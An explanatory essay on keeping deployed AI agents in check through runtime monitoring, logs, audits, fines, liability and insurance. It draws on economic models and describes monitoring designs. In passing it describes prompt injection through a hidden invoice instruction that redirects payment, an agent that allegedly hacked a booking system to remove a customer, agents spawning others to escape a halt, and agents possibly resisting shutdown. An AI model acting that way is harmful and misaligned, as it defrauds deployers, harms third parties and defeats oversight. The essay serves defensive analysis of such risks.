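# Continuous monitoring and after-the-fact penalties for deployed AI agents

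## What monitoring and penalties are, and what catching a harm in time means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little human direction at each step. For example, an agent can open an invoice, file it and pay it, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about it. Most current agents are large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) with access to tools such as a mailbox, a file store, a web browser or a bank's payment interface. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is the company or person that puts the agent into use.

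Firms and governments have two broad ways of keeping deployed AI agents in check. In runtime monitoring, people or software observe an agent's actions while it runs. After-the-fact penalties are the fines, damages awards and other sanctions that follow a breach or a harm. Monitoring can stop an agent partway through a mistake, while a penalty comes afterward and prevents harm only if firms expected it and took care beforehand. How much protection these methods give therefore depends heavily on how quickly a given harm becomes permanent.

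### An agent with the firm's files and bank account

A small wholesaler might use an agent to read incoming invoices, file them on a shared drive and pay suppliers. The firm chooses how closely to supervise it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, describes four levels of human involvement. At the first and strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as making a payment. At the third, it needs approval only at critical points, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set sum. At the fourth, a person only observes, perhaps with an audit later.

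The wholesaler has a reason to let its monitoring loosen, since an agent that needs constant supervision saves little labour. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale".

### Who sees the information, and who can act on it

The instruments of monitoring and penalty differ mainly in who gets the information and how late.

| Instrument | Who sees the information | Who can act on it | When |
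|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The deployer, the company hosting the agent, and tool providers such as the bank, each in part | Whoever reads it and controls the agent or the tool | Any time after the action, if someone looks |
| Telemetry report | A regulator or other outsider | The regulator, usually through the firm | On a schedule, from near-continuous to yearly |
| Blocking check | The checking software | The software itself | Before the action takes effect |
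| Alerting check | Staff on duty | The same staff | Minutes to days after the action |
| Audit | The auditor | Management, or a regulator that receives the findings | Weeks to years after |
| Fine | The regulator | The regulator | After an investigation |
| Liability | The victim, then a court | The court, if the victim sues | After a lawsuit or settlement |

A log is a stored record of what an agent did, when, and with whose permission. The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that developers can design an agent to produce detailed records of its own activity, which they cannot do with human workers. But different companies hold different parts of the record. Chan, Ezell and colleagues explain in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that the company hosting the agent can in principle see everything that goes in and out, while a tool provider sees only the requests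 that reach it. For example, the wholesaler's bank sees a payment instruction but not the email that prompted it. Some hosts also promise business customers that they will not keep logs. Under one Google arrangement that Chan and colleagues cite, logs last 72 hours, so an auditor who arrives in the second week will not find them.

A telemetry report sends data about running systems, at regular intervals, to someone outside the team that runs them. A regulator can use these reports to compare firms that cannot see each other's data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that reviewers need real-time access to logs, and possibly the authority to suspend an agent, because retrospective review no longer controls the risk. The paper, which had funding from Microsoft, makes a legal argument and does not test such a scheme. The EU's AI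 Act, by contrast, relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market, and companies can generally meet their later duties with periodic updates, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

An automated compliance check is software that tests an action against a rule. A blocking check can stop the action; an alerting check only notifies someone. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write such a rule as a function of four things:

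p = f(agent, steps so far, proposed next step, state of the organisation)

Here p is the probability that the proposed step breaks the policy. Unlike an ordinary permission, this check takes the "steps so far" into account. Emailing a spreadsheet to a supplier is usually harmless, but it may not be if the agent has just opened the payroll folder. A fixed list of allowed actions would give the same result in both cases. However, Chan and colleagues point out that a monitor that has to decide immediately can flag only what it can recognise immediately. Such a monitor is much better suited to clear rules, such as spending caps or bans on certain tools, than to questions of judgement.

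An audit is a periodic or one-off examination of records and systems by someone other than the team that runs them. The open questions listed by the US standards institute, NIST (2026), include how audits should fit together with continuous monitoring and how often to monitor.

Regulators impose fines, and courts enforce liability, which is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Under the AI Act, authorities can also require a company to withdraw or recall a system, which protects later customers but doesn't help the one already harmed. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue, so a victim has to rely on other law, and first has to find out that an agent was involved.

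### From the action to the penalty

Suppose the wholesaler receives an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to pay into a different bank account. IMDA describes a similar attack in a joint test by Google and Singaporean agencies. Researchers gave an agent malicious instructions through a third party's chatbot, and in some runs the agent visited whatever web address they named.

When an agent wrongly pays an invoice, its log and the bank record the payment within seconds. Recognition comes after a delay of unknown length, when someone able to respond realises that the payment was wrong. It might come from an alert, a bookkeeper's review of the accounts on Friday, or a call from the real supplier about an unpaid bill. Someone must then decide how to respond, for example by freezing the agent or just querying the payment, and carry out the stop. The report follows, and goes to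 the bank, to anyone affected, and, if this was a serious incident, to the authorities. A serious incident is an event grave enough to trigger a legal duty to report, and the threshold differs from law to law. The penalty, if there is one, comes last. If the bank had rejected the transfer, the event would have been a near miss, meaning one that could have caused serious harm but did not, and it might have been recorded only in the log.

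Detection time is the time from the harmful action to its recognition, and response time is the time from recognition to the moment the agent stops. Logging a harmful action does not detect it if nobody reads the log. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST survey of experts and literature, reports a concern that human reviewers cannot keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. It also lists fragmented logging across many machines as a barrier, which lengthens detection time even for a firm that checks its logs.

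The stop can come before the human decision. IMDA suggests that a high-priority alert might halt the agent until a reviewer has assessed it. The agent then sits idle whenever the alert is a false alarm, meaning that the flagged action was acceptable. Halting one agent may not be enough, because it can start other agents to do parts of its task. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when an agent had done so.

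### The test for "in time"

Monitoring catches a harm in time if

detection time + response time < time to irreversible harm

where the time to irreversible harm runs from the harmful action to the point at which its damage can no longer be undone.

Car engineers already work to a rule of this form. The safety standard ISO 26262, which *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) summarises, requires that the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state be less than the time from the fault to the hazardous event. In *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the scheme to networked devices, the time from fault to hazardous event is the minimum time in which a failure could occur. The limit is therefore set by the worst case, so a team that responds in five minutes on average does not meet it if some payments clear in one minute.

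The security writer Winn Schwartau writes the same inequality as P > D + R, meaning that protection must last longer than detection and response together. In his example of a jewellery robbery, the alarm and the police take a total of 121 seconds and the shop window offers no protection, so robbers who finish within two minutes get away. This version draws attention to P. A shopkeeper who cannot make the police come faster can fit stronger glass. Likewise, the wholesaler can hold every payment for a day, queue outgoing email or keep backups, all of which lengthen the time to irreversible harm without requiring anyone to react faster. Holding payments and email does give up some of the speed the firm wanted from an agent.

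This test is harder to apply to agents than to brakes. A carmaker can work out before sale how long a fault takes to become dangerous. An agent with a mailbox and a browser can do things whose consequences nobody listed, so the time to irreversible harm is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. A case study in IMDA's framework shows how the estimate can go wrong. Dayos, an enterprise software company, lets an agent handle 60% of its internal IT tickets with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. The company's reasoning is that every action in this group is reversible, which seems right for a password reset. But the group also includes requests for access to systems, and withdrawing a mistaken permission after two weeks does not undo whatever the person read or copied in the meantime.

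Some invented numbers show what speed does to the test. An agent takes ten actions a minute. At 9:00 it misunderstands an instruction, and an alert goes out at once, but nobody reads the alert until 9:30. By then the agent has taken 300 actions. If stopping it takes another five minutes, the total is 350. In general:

actions before the stop = actions per minute × (detection time + response time)

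To keep the number down to ten, the firm would have to notice and stop the agent within a single minute.

Whether 9:30 was in time depends on what the 300 actions were. If the agent moved files into the wrong folders and the firm keeps backups for a month, the firm can recover everything, and stopping the agent after half an hour was soon enough. If the agent emailed 300 customers' account statements to the wrong people, each harm was done once the email was sent, and monitoring caught none of them in time. Stopping the agent at 9:30 instead of five in the afternoon was still worthwhile, because it prevented another 4,500 emails. But only a blocking check or a person's prior approval could have stopped the first email.

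A half-hour delay can happen even when staff are reasonably careful. At ten actions a minute, the agent takes 4,800 in an eight-hour day, and a check that wrongly flags one in a hundred acceptable actions would produce about 48 false alarms. Staff who see that many will start reading them in batches.

### Penalties act earlier

A fine cannot pass this test, because it comes after the harm. Any preventive effect comes months earlier, when the wholesaler decides whether the agent may pay suppliers without approval, and up to what amount. If the prospect of a fine persuades the firm to require a signature above €5,000, it prevents losses that a monitor would otherwise have had to detect. The fine only punishes if nobody at the firm considered it beforehand. Deterrence theory covers how much firms respond to the prospect of a fine.

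Reed and colleagues doubt that the threat of a penalty works well for agents, because firms cannot guard against behaviour they cannot foresee. Their argument is more convincing for particular errors than for the general risk. The wholesaler does not need to imagine the exact wording of a fraudulent invoice to know that an agent with unlimited payment rights could lose a lot of money. Reed and colleagues also conclude that firms must use technical limits on what an agent can do, and a penalty can give firms a reason to take that sort of precaution.

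Reed and colleagues also object that monitoring creates evidence against the firm that does it. A firm that watches closely can no longer plead ignorance, so they expect firms to prefer not knowing about a harm when the knowledge would come too late to prevent it but early enough to establish responsibility. They give reasoning for this but no data. If they are right, a penalty can weaken the monitoring that it relies on for proof, unless the law also requires the firm to keep and share its logs.

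### Five kinds of harm

Harms differ in how much time there is to stop them and in who can notice them. Five kinds matter most for comparing monitoring with penalties, and one event can belong to several.

Fast, irreversible actions leave seconds or less to prevent harm. Examples are making a payment that clears at once, deleting data that has no backup, and sending a confidential file to a stranger. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent without a human in the loop may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices.

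An agent's intrusion into another organisation's network can last hours or days. It usually takes many steps, from finding a weakness to copying data, and these can leave traces in the agent's log and on the target's machines. This gives monitoring a better chance of catching the intrusion in time. But the organisation under attack cannot switch the agent off, and the deployer may not know that the agent is attacking anyone.

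Slow harms become visible only in aggregate. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period. Any one rejection may look defensible, and the bias appears only across many decisions, perhaps only across many companies. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a harmless version of the problem, in which the developer Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. The loss was clear by the end of the month, though any single sale might not have looked alarming. In such cases, an audit of the totals can catch much that a check on individual actions would miss.

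Some harms are visible only to the victim. When an agent deceives a customer or wrongly turns down a claim, its log may show a task completed normally. For financial scams, Chan and colleagues sketch a remedy in which outsiders complain to a regulator, the regulator traces the agent through an identifier attached to its transactions, and the host investigates the agent or shuts it down. Detection time then depends on how soon victims realise what has happened and find somewhere to complain.

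Rare, very large harms are the hardest to prepare for. Reed and colleagues describe agents at different financial firms that are built on similar models and data, adopt the same strategy without agreeing to, and together move a market fast enough to threaten the whole system. Chan and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs fell into a destabilising feedback loop. Each firm's monitor might show nothing unusual until late in such an event. Because these events are rare, there are few past cases for setting an alert threshold. The damage may also exceed what the firms responsible could pay.

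## The economic theory of preventing harm by rules, monitoring and penalties

Since the 1960s, economists have modelled how people and firms respond to the prospect of a penalty. They developed these models for burglars, polluters and careless drivers, so the models can inform reasoning about AI agents but don't provide measurements of how agents behave.

### How large a fine has to be

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Suppose the offence brings a gain G, and a penalty F follows with probability p. An offender who is neutral about risk values a 10% chance of losing €100 exactly like a certain loss of €10. For such an offender, the penalty deters when

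p × F > G

If a firm saves €2 million by deploying an agent without safeguards, and a regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, the fine has to exceed €20 million to deter the firm. A €10 million fine has an expected cost of €1 million, so the firm still gains €1 million on average.

Now suppose that everything the firm owns, savings included, is worth €5 million. No fine can take more than that, so the expected loss is at most €500,000, even if the legislature sets the fine at €1 billion. But if the chance of detection, p, rises above 40%, a fine that takes the full €5 million creates an expected loss of more than €2 million, which is enough to deter the firm. Logs and telemetry reports can therefore deter a firm that a larger fine would not, because they raise the chance of detection.

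But in Becker's own analysis, detection costs money because someone has to pay for police and courts, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one owner to another. If offenders respond only to the expected fine, p × F, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and that real offenders may not be neutral about risk. He also cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich for seven American felonies, including robbery and car theft, in which the probability of punishment usually had a larger effect than its size. Firms may well respond differently.

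Frequent detection has another advantage when the offender is running an AI agent. In Becker's model, catching an offender serves to punish and deter. Catching an agent that is emailing the wrong people at 9:30 also prevents the emails it would have sent that afternoon. A policy of rare detection and huge fines gives up this benefit.

### What liability has over a rulebook

A regulator that wants to fine firms for skipping safeguards must first specify which safeguards it requires. Under liability, no such list is needed, because the court waits until someone is harmed and then makes the injurer pay for the harm.

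A deployer knows which accounts its agent can reach, how much money passes through them and which employee would notice a mistake, while a regulator writing one rule for thousands of deployers knows almost none of this. Having to pay for every misdirected payment gives the deployer a reason to use what it knows. It may take precautions that no inspector would think to look for, such as phoning any supplier whose bank details have changed. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* similarly argues that the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to look for risks and build protections before release.

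The strength of this argument depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful it was, so it gains from every precaution worth its cost, even if no one else can see it. Under negligence, it pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. The court then has to judge the precautions, and those it can't see count for less. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

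### Four conditions, applied to agents

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that societies are broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. AI agents do not fit neatly into either category of risk.

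*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a case in which the firm knows one component of the possible harm and the regulator knows another. The deployer of an agent knows what permissions it has granted, but may not know of a weakness that every copy of the underlying model shares. If it underestimates this weakness, it will take only as much care as its mistaken estimate warrants, even if it expects to pay in full for any harm. A regulator could correct the mistake with a rule, but only if someone has told it about the weakness, which the model's developer may well discover first.

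Ability to pay is a more serious problem. Let h be the harm, y the injurer's assets and q the chance that the victim sues. In Shavell's model the firm chooses its precautions as if an accident cost

q × (the smaller of h and y)

Suppose a deployer with €5 million in assets runs an agent that could do €50 million of harm, and the victims would sue half the time. The deployer's expected loss from an accident is €2.5 million, a twentieth of the harm. A safeguard that cuts the risk of an accident by one percentage point is therefore worth €500,000 to society but only €25,000 to the deployer. Small firms have always been able to cause more harm than they could pay for, but agents make this easier because three people can run thousands of copies.

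One response is to hold someone richer responsible. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the companies that host and deploy their models. This works less well when a business builds its agent on an open model, which anyone can download and alter, because the developer then has little control over what the business does with the model.

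According to Shavell, those who cause harm most easily escape lawsuits when the harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. Both can be true of harm caused by agents. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that the opacity of AI systems and the number of companies behind them make it hard for victims to gather evidence. Liability is also less clear across borders. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm may be liable, but the law on the American provider's share is unsettled. Other harms, such as losing a place in a gym class, are so small that few people would sue even if they learned the cause. In an Australian case that Axios describes, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

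Lior argues that courts can sometimes judge opaque systems without looking inside them. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. This argument is persuasive where the harm is obvious, but it does not help someone whose insurance claim an agent has wrongly refused and who assumes the refusal was correct. Logs raise q in such cases, if the victim or the court can obtain them.

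*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives two extreme examples of how the running costs of liability and regulation compare. The threat of a lawsuit is a cheap way to make people careful when they fell a tree in the garden, and requiring permits would be absurd. For air pollution, rules cost less than letting every person who breathes the air sue every factory. AI agents cause both kinds of harm. An €80,000 payment to a fraudster is worth a lawsuit, but a €3 billing error is not, even if a million such errors cost €3 million in total. An automated compliance check could catch many of those errors cheaply, but its costs, including staff time spent on false alarms, arise every day, while the costs of liability arise only after harm.

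### Insurers as monitors

Compulsory insurance is a standard remedy for injurers that cannot pay. The insurer compensates the victims, so it has a reason to check what the deployer does. It might demand logs or charge less for an agent that cannot make payments alone. Without insurance, the safeguard was worth €25,000 to the deployer with €5 million. With insurance, it would cut the insurer's expected payout by €250,000, since victims sue half the time. If the premium falls by the same amount, the safeguard is worth ten times as much to the deployer as before.

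For insurance to work here, the deployer has to buy enough cover and the insurer has to be able to see the deployer's precautions. Left to itself, the deployer probably won't buy enough, because most of the premium would go towards losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the insurer can't see the precautions, a careless deployer pays the same premium as a careful one, and insurance makes both less careful.

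The market for AI insurance is young. Tran describes major insurers piloting policies for financial losses from chatbots' false statements. According to Tran, private insurance works best where victims are easy to identify and harm is easy to measure, while insurance for nuclear accidents has often needed government backing. Insurers therefore seem plausible monitors of agents that pay invoices. Rare, very large harms are much harder for them to price because there are few past claims.

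### Why rules and lawsuits can work better together

Shavell's model also covers firms that must both meet a safety standard and pay for any harm they still cause. The regulator cannot tell firms apart, so it sets one standard for all of them.

Suppose nine small deployers each have an agent that could do €100,000 of harm, and one large deployer has an agent that could do €10 million. A firm that spends x thousand euros on care has a one-in-x chance of an accident. All ten firms can pay for the harm they cause, but victims sue only a quarter of the time. The table shows the best result each policy can achieve, in thousands of euros.

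| Policy | Each small deployer spends | The large deployer spends | Expected harm, all ten | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard, no liability | 33 | 33 | 330 | 660 |
| Liability, no standard | 5 | 50 | 380 | 475 |
| Standard of 10 plus liability | 10 | 50 | 290 | 430 |
| Ideal care by everyone | 10 | 100 | 190 | 380 |

A single standard of 33 is far too strict for the small deployers and far too lax for the large one. Under liability alone, each deployer takes care in proportion to its ideal level, but only half as much as it should, because victims so rarely sue. When a standard is combined with liability, the standard brings the small deployers up to the right level, and the threat of a lawsuit keeps the large one well above the standard. The best standard also falls from 33 to 10, since it no longer has to restrain the most dangerous firm.

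Combining a standard with liability is not always worthwhile. Shavell shows that liability adds nothing to a good standard if lawsuits are rare enough or injurers' assets are low enough. The standard is unnecessary if injurers always pay in full for the harm they cause.

Shavell's model assumes that every firm obeys the standard as a condition of doing business, and it leaves out the cost of checking compliance. This is a weakness when applying the model to AI agents, because checking is much of the difficulty. An inspector can see whether a chimney has a filter, but can less easily see whether anyone reads a deployer's alerts. A standard for agents therefore needs its own monitoring and a penalty large enough to satisfy Becker's condition.

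The published version of *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) also finds that rules and liability can complement each other, but for a different reason. In its model, the firm can pay damages and its victims always sue, but the firm does not know how much care a court will demand. When it considers spending a little more on care, it takes into account both that accidents would become less likely or less costly and that a court would be less likely to find it negligent.

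If the firm knows the court's standard almost exactly, the second effect is very strong. A small extra precaution can take the firm from full liability to none, so firms tend to take slightly too much care. If the standard is very vague, a small precaution hardly changes the likely verdict, and the firm gives less weight to the accident itself because it may well escape paying. It then takes too little care, and a compulsory minimum can correct the shortfall. As in Shavell's model, the minimum should be lower than it would be without liability. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) later completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

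The 1987 version gives car accidents as an example of a settled standard and genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of a vague one. The standard for AI agents is closer to the one for genetic engineering. Calo notes that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. This reason for adding a minimum standard therefore applies now, but it may weaken as courts decide more cases.

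Another reason to combine liability with safety regulation is that money cannot fully repair some harms. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines cases where potential victims can affect their own exposure to a risk. When compensation can only be partial, as after a death or serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the best policy may include a safety standard. A leaked medical record is a milder example of the same problem, because damages cannot make it secret again.

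Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that replacing litigation with regulation can be efficient when an activity's benefits to other people exceed the harm that too little care could cause. They assume that courts and regulators both make mistakes about whether a firm should have taken a precaution. A firm that fears a mistaken verdict may therefore avoid an activity that would have greatly benefited others. It is hard to tell in advance whether the benefits of a given use of agents exceed the potential harm, and a deployer has an interest in claiming that they do.

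### Whether penalties can reach software

All these models depend on someone responding to the penalty. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling a person acting on another's behalf are weaker when an AI agent acts instead.

Incentives work on people through self-interest, which software does not have by default. Kolt, following the philosopher Matthew Oliver, points out that programming an agent to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency tries to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence, which incentives do not fix. For example, a bonus would not help a customer service agent that misstates a company's refund policy. Monitoring becomes expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and it requires people to check systems designed to outperform them. AI monitors could keep pace, but they share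 the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter an AI agent. An employer can dismiss a dishonest employee, but shutting down an agent may be costly if the business depends on it, or difficult if the agent resists.

The points about incentives and enforcement are right about the agent, but they matter less than they seem to because the court fines the firm, which does care about money. Becker's condition requires only one party that can compare the expected fine, p × F, with the gain, G. Liability gives a haulage company a reason to maintain its lorries' brakes, even though the brakes have no self-interest. Kolt's article still recommends liability as one of three principles, along with visibility into what agents do and attention to interests beyond the user's.

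The remaining doubt, close to that of Reed and colleagues, is that a deployer may not know which safeguard will stop its agent from misreading an unusual instruction, whereas a haulage company knows what new brake pads achieve. In that case, a larger penalty leads the deployer to set tighter limits on what the agent may do but makes the agent little more reliable.

Kolt's argument about the limits of monitoring is strong for human reviewers but weaker for checks that block actions. A spending cap, for example, acts as fast as the agent does and works even if nobody can explain why the agent wanted to pay. Kolt writes that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them, which is true only of monitoring that just sends alerts. The argument is hardest to answer for decisions that nobody can judge at the time, such as how an agent should price an online shop's stock. A monitor has no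 clear error to detect there, and the firm may learn that the prices were wrong only from its accounts.

### A penalty for failing to monitor

Monitoring raises the chance of detection, and penalties give firms a reason to monitor, so an obvious design is to require monitoring by law. The law would fine a deployer for failing to monitor its agent properly, even if no harm follows, and would still provide damages for any harm that occurs. US regulators took roughly this approach when they penalised the trading firm Knight Capital over weak controls on its software. Calo includes monitoring among the things a plaintiff could challenge, so negligence law can reach a similar result, but only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

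In Becker's model, a much smaller fine can deter if it punishes the failure to monitor rather than the resulting harm. Suppose a deployer saves €200,000 a year by not monitoring its agent. Each year there is a 1% chance of serious harm, and the authorities trace half of such cases. If they can fine the deployer only after harm, the probability of a fine is 0.5% a year, and the fine has to exceed €40 million. If instead an inspector visits one deployer in four each year and can tell whether the monitoring works, the probability is 25%, and a fine of just over €800,000 is enough, which the firm with €5 million can pay.

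A firm that faces a fine for missing logs will keep logs but may never read them. An inspector would learn more by planting a harmless forbidden action and timing how long the staff take to notice it and stop the agent.

Under this design, a firm that monitors its agent also collects evidence against itself, as Reed and colleagues object. Suppose outsiders discover 10% of the harms that an unmonitored agent causes. Monitoring would prevent half of the harms, but the records would raise the chance of discovery to 80% for the rest. For every ten harms an unmonitored agent would cause, a firm that doesn't monitor pays for one. A firm that monitors prevents five and pays for four of the remaining five, so its penalties quadruple even though it has halved the harm.

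In general, monitoring reduces what the firm pays for harm only if

share of harms caught in time > 1 − (chance of discovery without monitoring ÷ chance with it)

which is 87.5% in this example. A deployer whose agent files documents, with good backups, might reach that. A deployer that relies on alerts to supervise an agent's outgoing email will not, because the alert comes after the message has gone. The temptation not to look is therefore strongest where harm is quick and permanent. A blocking check fares better, since it prevents the harm that would have led to the penalty. Even so, it leaves a record of near misses, which a plaintiff could use to show that the firm knew of the danger.

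Raising the penalty for harm makes this worse. At €1 million per harm, the firm that monitors pays €3 million more for every ten harms than the firm that does not. If a firm typically causes ten harms a year, the fine for not monitoring has to exceed €12 million at the same rate of inspection, even before counting the cost of monitoring. The firm with €5 million again cannot pay that much.

Lawmakers have cheaper ways to restore the incentive. They can reduce the penalty for harms that a firm finds and reports itself, as safe harbours for early reporting do. In the example, a reduction of more than three quarters would make the monitored firm's penalties lower than the other firm's. They can also let courts treat missing logs as evidence against the firm, so that failing to monitor no longer protects it. This second remedy works only if someone outside the firm notices the harm.

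## How runtime monitoring of agents works, and how it performs in tests

When the wholesaler's agent pays an invoice, the language model only writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the values to use. Ordinary software then carries out the call. Monitoring can prevent a wrong payment only if it acts after the model writes the call and before the software carries it out.

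### One payment, from request to record

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides the work among four components. The planner, an AI model, proposes the payment. A gateway approves or blocks it. An effector, the only component that holds the bank credentials, makes the payment, and a recorder logs what happened.

Suppose the agent asks to pay an invoice for €4,200. The software first attaches an identity and a permission to the request. The task runs under a "contract" that names the person or department the agent acts for, the actions it may take, and when the permission starts and ends. The gateway checks that nobody has revoked the contract and that it covers this kind of payment. It then applies the firm's rules and allows or denies the payment. Kaptein and colleagues add a middle outcome, in which the software pauses the task, asks a person, and resumes from the same point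 once they answer. If the payment goes ahead, the effector makes it and the recorder logs it.

An investigator would learn little from an entry that read only "payment sent, 09:00". The example below fills in the main fields of Rhodes and Kang's design for the wholesaler.

| Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Accounts department, through invoice agent 3 | Who the agent was acting for |
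| Capability and scope | Pay approved suppliers, up to €5,000 | What it had permission to do |
| Decision | Allowed, payment rules version 12 | Which rules applied at the time |
| Input fingerprint | Hash of the invoice and the payment instruction | Which documents the agent acted on |
| Effect | External payment, account ending 0417 | What changed in the world |
| Time and sequence number | 09:00:03, entry 1,182 | What came before and after |
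| Previous entry's fingerprint | Hash of entry 1,181 | Whether anyone has altered the record |
| Signature | Recorder's digital signature | Which component wrote the entry |

A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and changing even one digit of the data produces a different string. Each log entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so if someone alters Tuesday's payment, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite and re-sign every entry since Tuesday, which requires the recorder's key.

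The log also includes refusals. In this design, nothing may take effect after a refusal on the same branch of a task, and the validating software rejects any record that breaks this rule.

In a prototype on a single machine, the checks and records added only about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task, and a typical eight-entry log took up only 1.1 kilobytes.

An unaltered log can still be incomplete. The recorder captures every payment only if every payment goes through the gateway. Rhodes and Kang treat this as an assumption about how the firm manages its credentials, which cryptography can't guarantee. Even a complete log doesn't ensure that a payment was correct. If the wholesaler paid a fraudulent invoice, the signed, tamper-evident log would still show an authorised payment.

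The firm also has to decide what happens when the monitoring fails. It can stop all agents (fail closed) or let them carry on unchecked (fail open). In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) measured a version of this choice by feeding forged records to a test system. When the system refused high-risk actions that it could not verify, 1.3% of the forgeries got through, compared with 18.4% when it let such actions proceed. The stricter setting reduced the system's availability by 8.2% during the attack. That reduction may be too much for an agent that files documents, but it seems worth accepting for one that pays suppliers.

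### Rules on single actions

The simplest checks test one action against a fixed rule, such as a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers or a ban on payments at night. If a rule concerns only the agent, such as a requirement that it have a registered owner, the software can check it once, before the task starts. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same action, so an auditor can repeat the check a year later.

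A fixed rule can use only the information in the call, which may be very little. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". This deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another, because a file in each project defines what "clean" means. A rule about the command's wording therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

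### Rules on sequences

Other harms result from steps that are each acceptable on their own. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with one agent that advises on company deals and another that trades shares. The advisory agent is allowed to read about a pending deal and to ask the trading agent for help with a task. If it does both, confidential information may cross a legally required barrier, even though neither agent has exceeded its permissions. Checking for this requires a shared record of both agents' actions.

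A sequence rule can also give a graduated score. One of Kaptein and colleagues' rules rates any outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far:

risk score = highest sensitivity read ÷ top of the scale

If the agent has opened a file rated 3 out of 4 for sensitivity, every external message it proposes afterwards scores 0.75, even a harmless one. The software keeps a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history at each step.

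Scores from several rules combine into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Ten rules that each give a 5% chance of a violation combine to give about a 40% chance that at least one is violated. A firm that keeps adding sensible rules may therefore find that its agents are constantly stopped, even if no single rule stops them often. The formula also treats the scores as true, independent probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom belong to a company that sells such a system, concede that the scores are only ratings of severity so far, because nobody has enough labelled data to calibrate them. They recommend running each new rule in alert-only mode before letting it block anything. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

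*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tests rules about the order of events. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds words such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. An example would be "do not pay a new account until a person has confirmed it". After each step, a labelling program, which can be a small AI model, records which relevant facts are now true. A second program then works out which part of the rule still has to be met. If the agent has neither paid nor obtained confirmation, the rule still applies in full. If the confirmation arrives first, the rule is satisfied and no longer needs checking. If the payment comes first, the program reports a violation and can identify the step that caused it.

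Writing rules formally exposes gaps in their ordinary wording. Alamdari and colleagues mention the rule that a firm must eventually pay every valid invoice. No log, however long, can prove that the firm broke this rule, because it might still pay later. The rule needs a deadline to be enforceable.

The same program can audit old logs or monitor each new step as it happens. Another version also intervenes. It estimates whether the agent is likely to break a rule within the next few steps and, if so, changes the agent's instructions or output before it does.

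In the audit test, AI agents delivered packages, cooked meals and carried out science experiments in three simulated environments, with rules to follow. The researchers then compared two ways of finding violations in the logs. One gave an AI model the log and the rules in plain English and asked it to judge whether the rules had been broken. The other used an AI model only to label facts and left the reasoning to the logic program. The second method was more accurate, and even with small labelling models it matched or beat the largest models used as judges.

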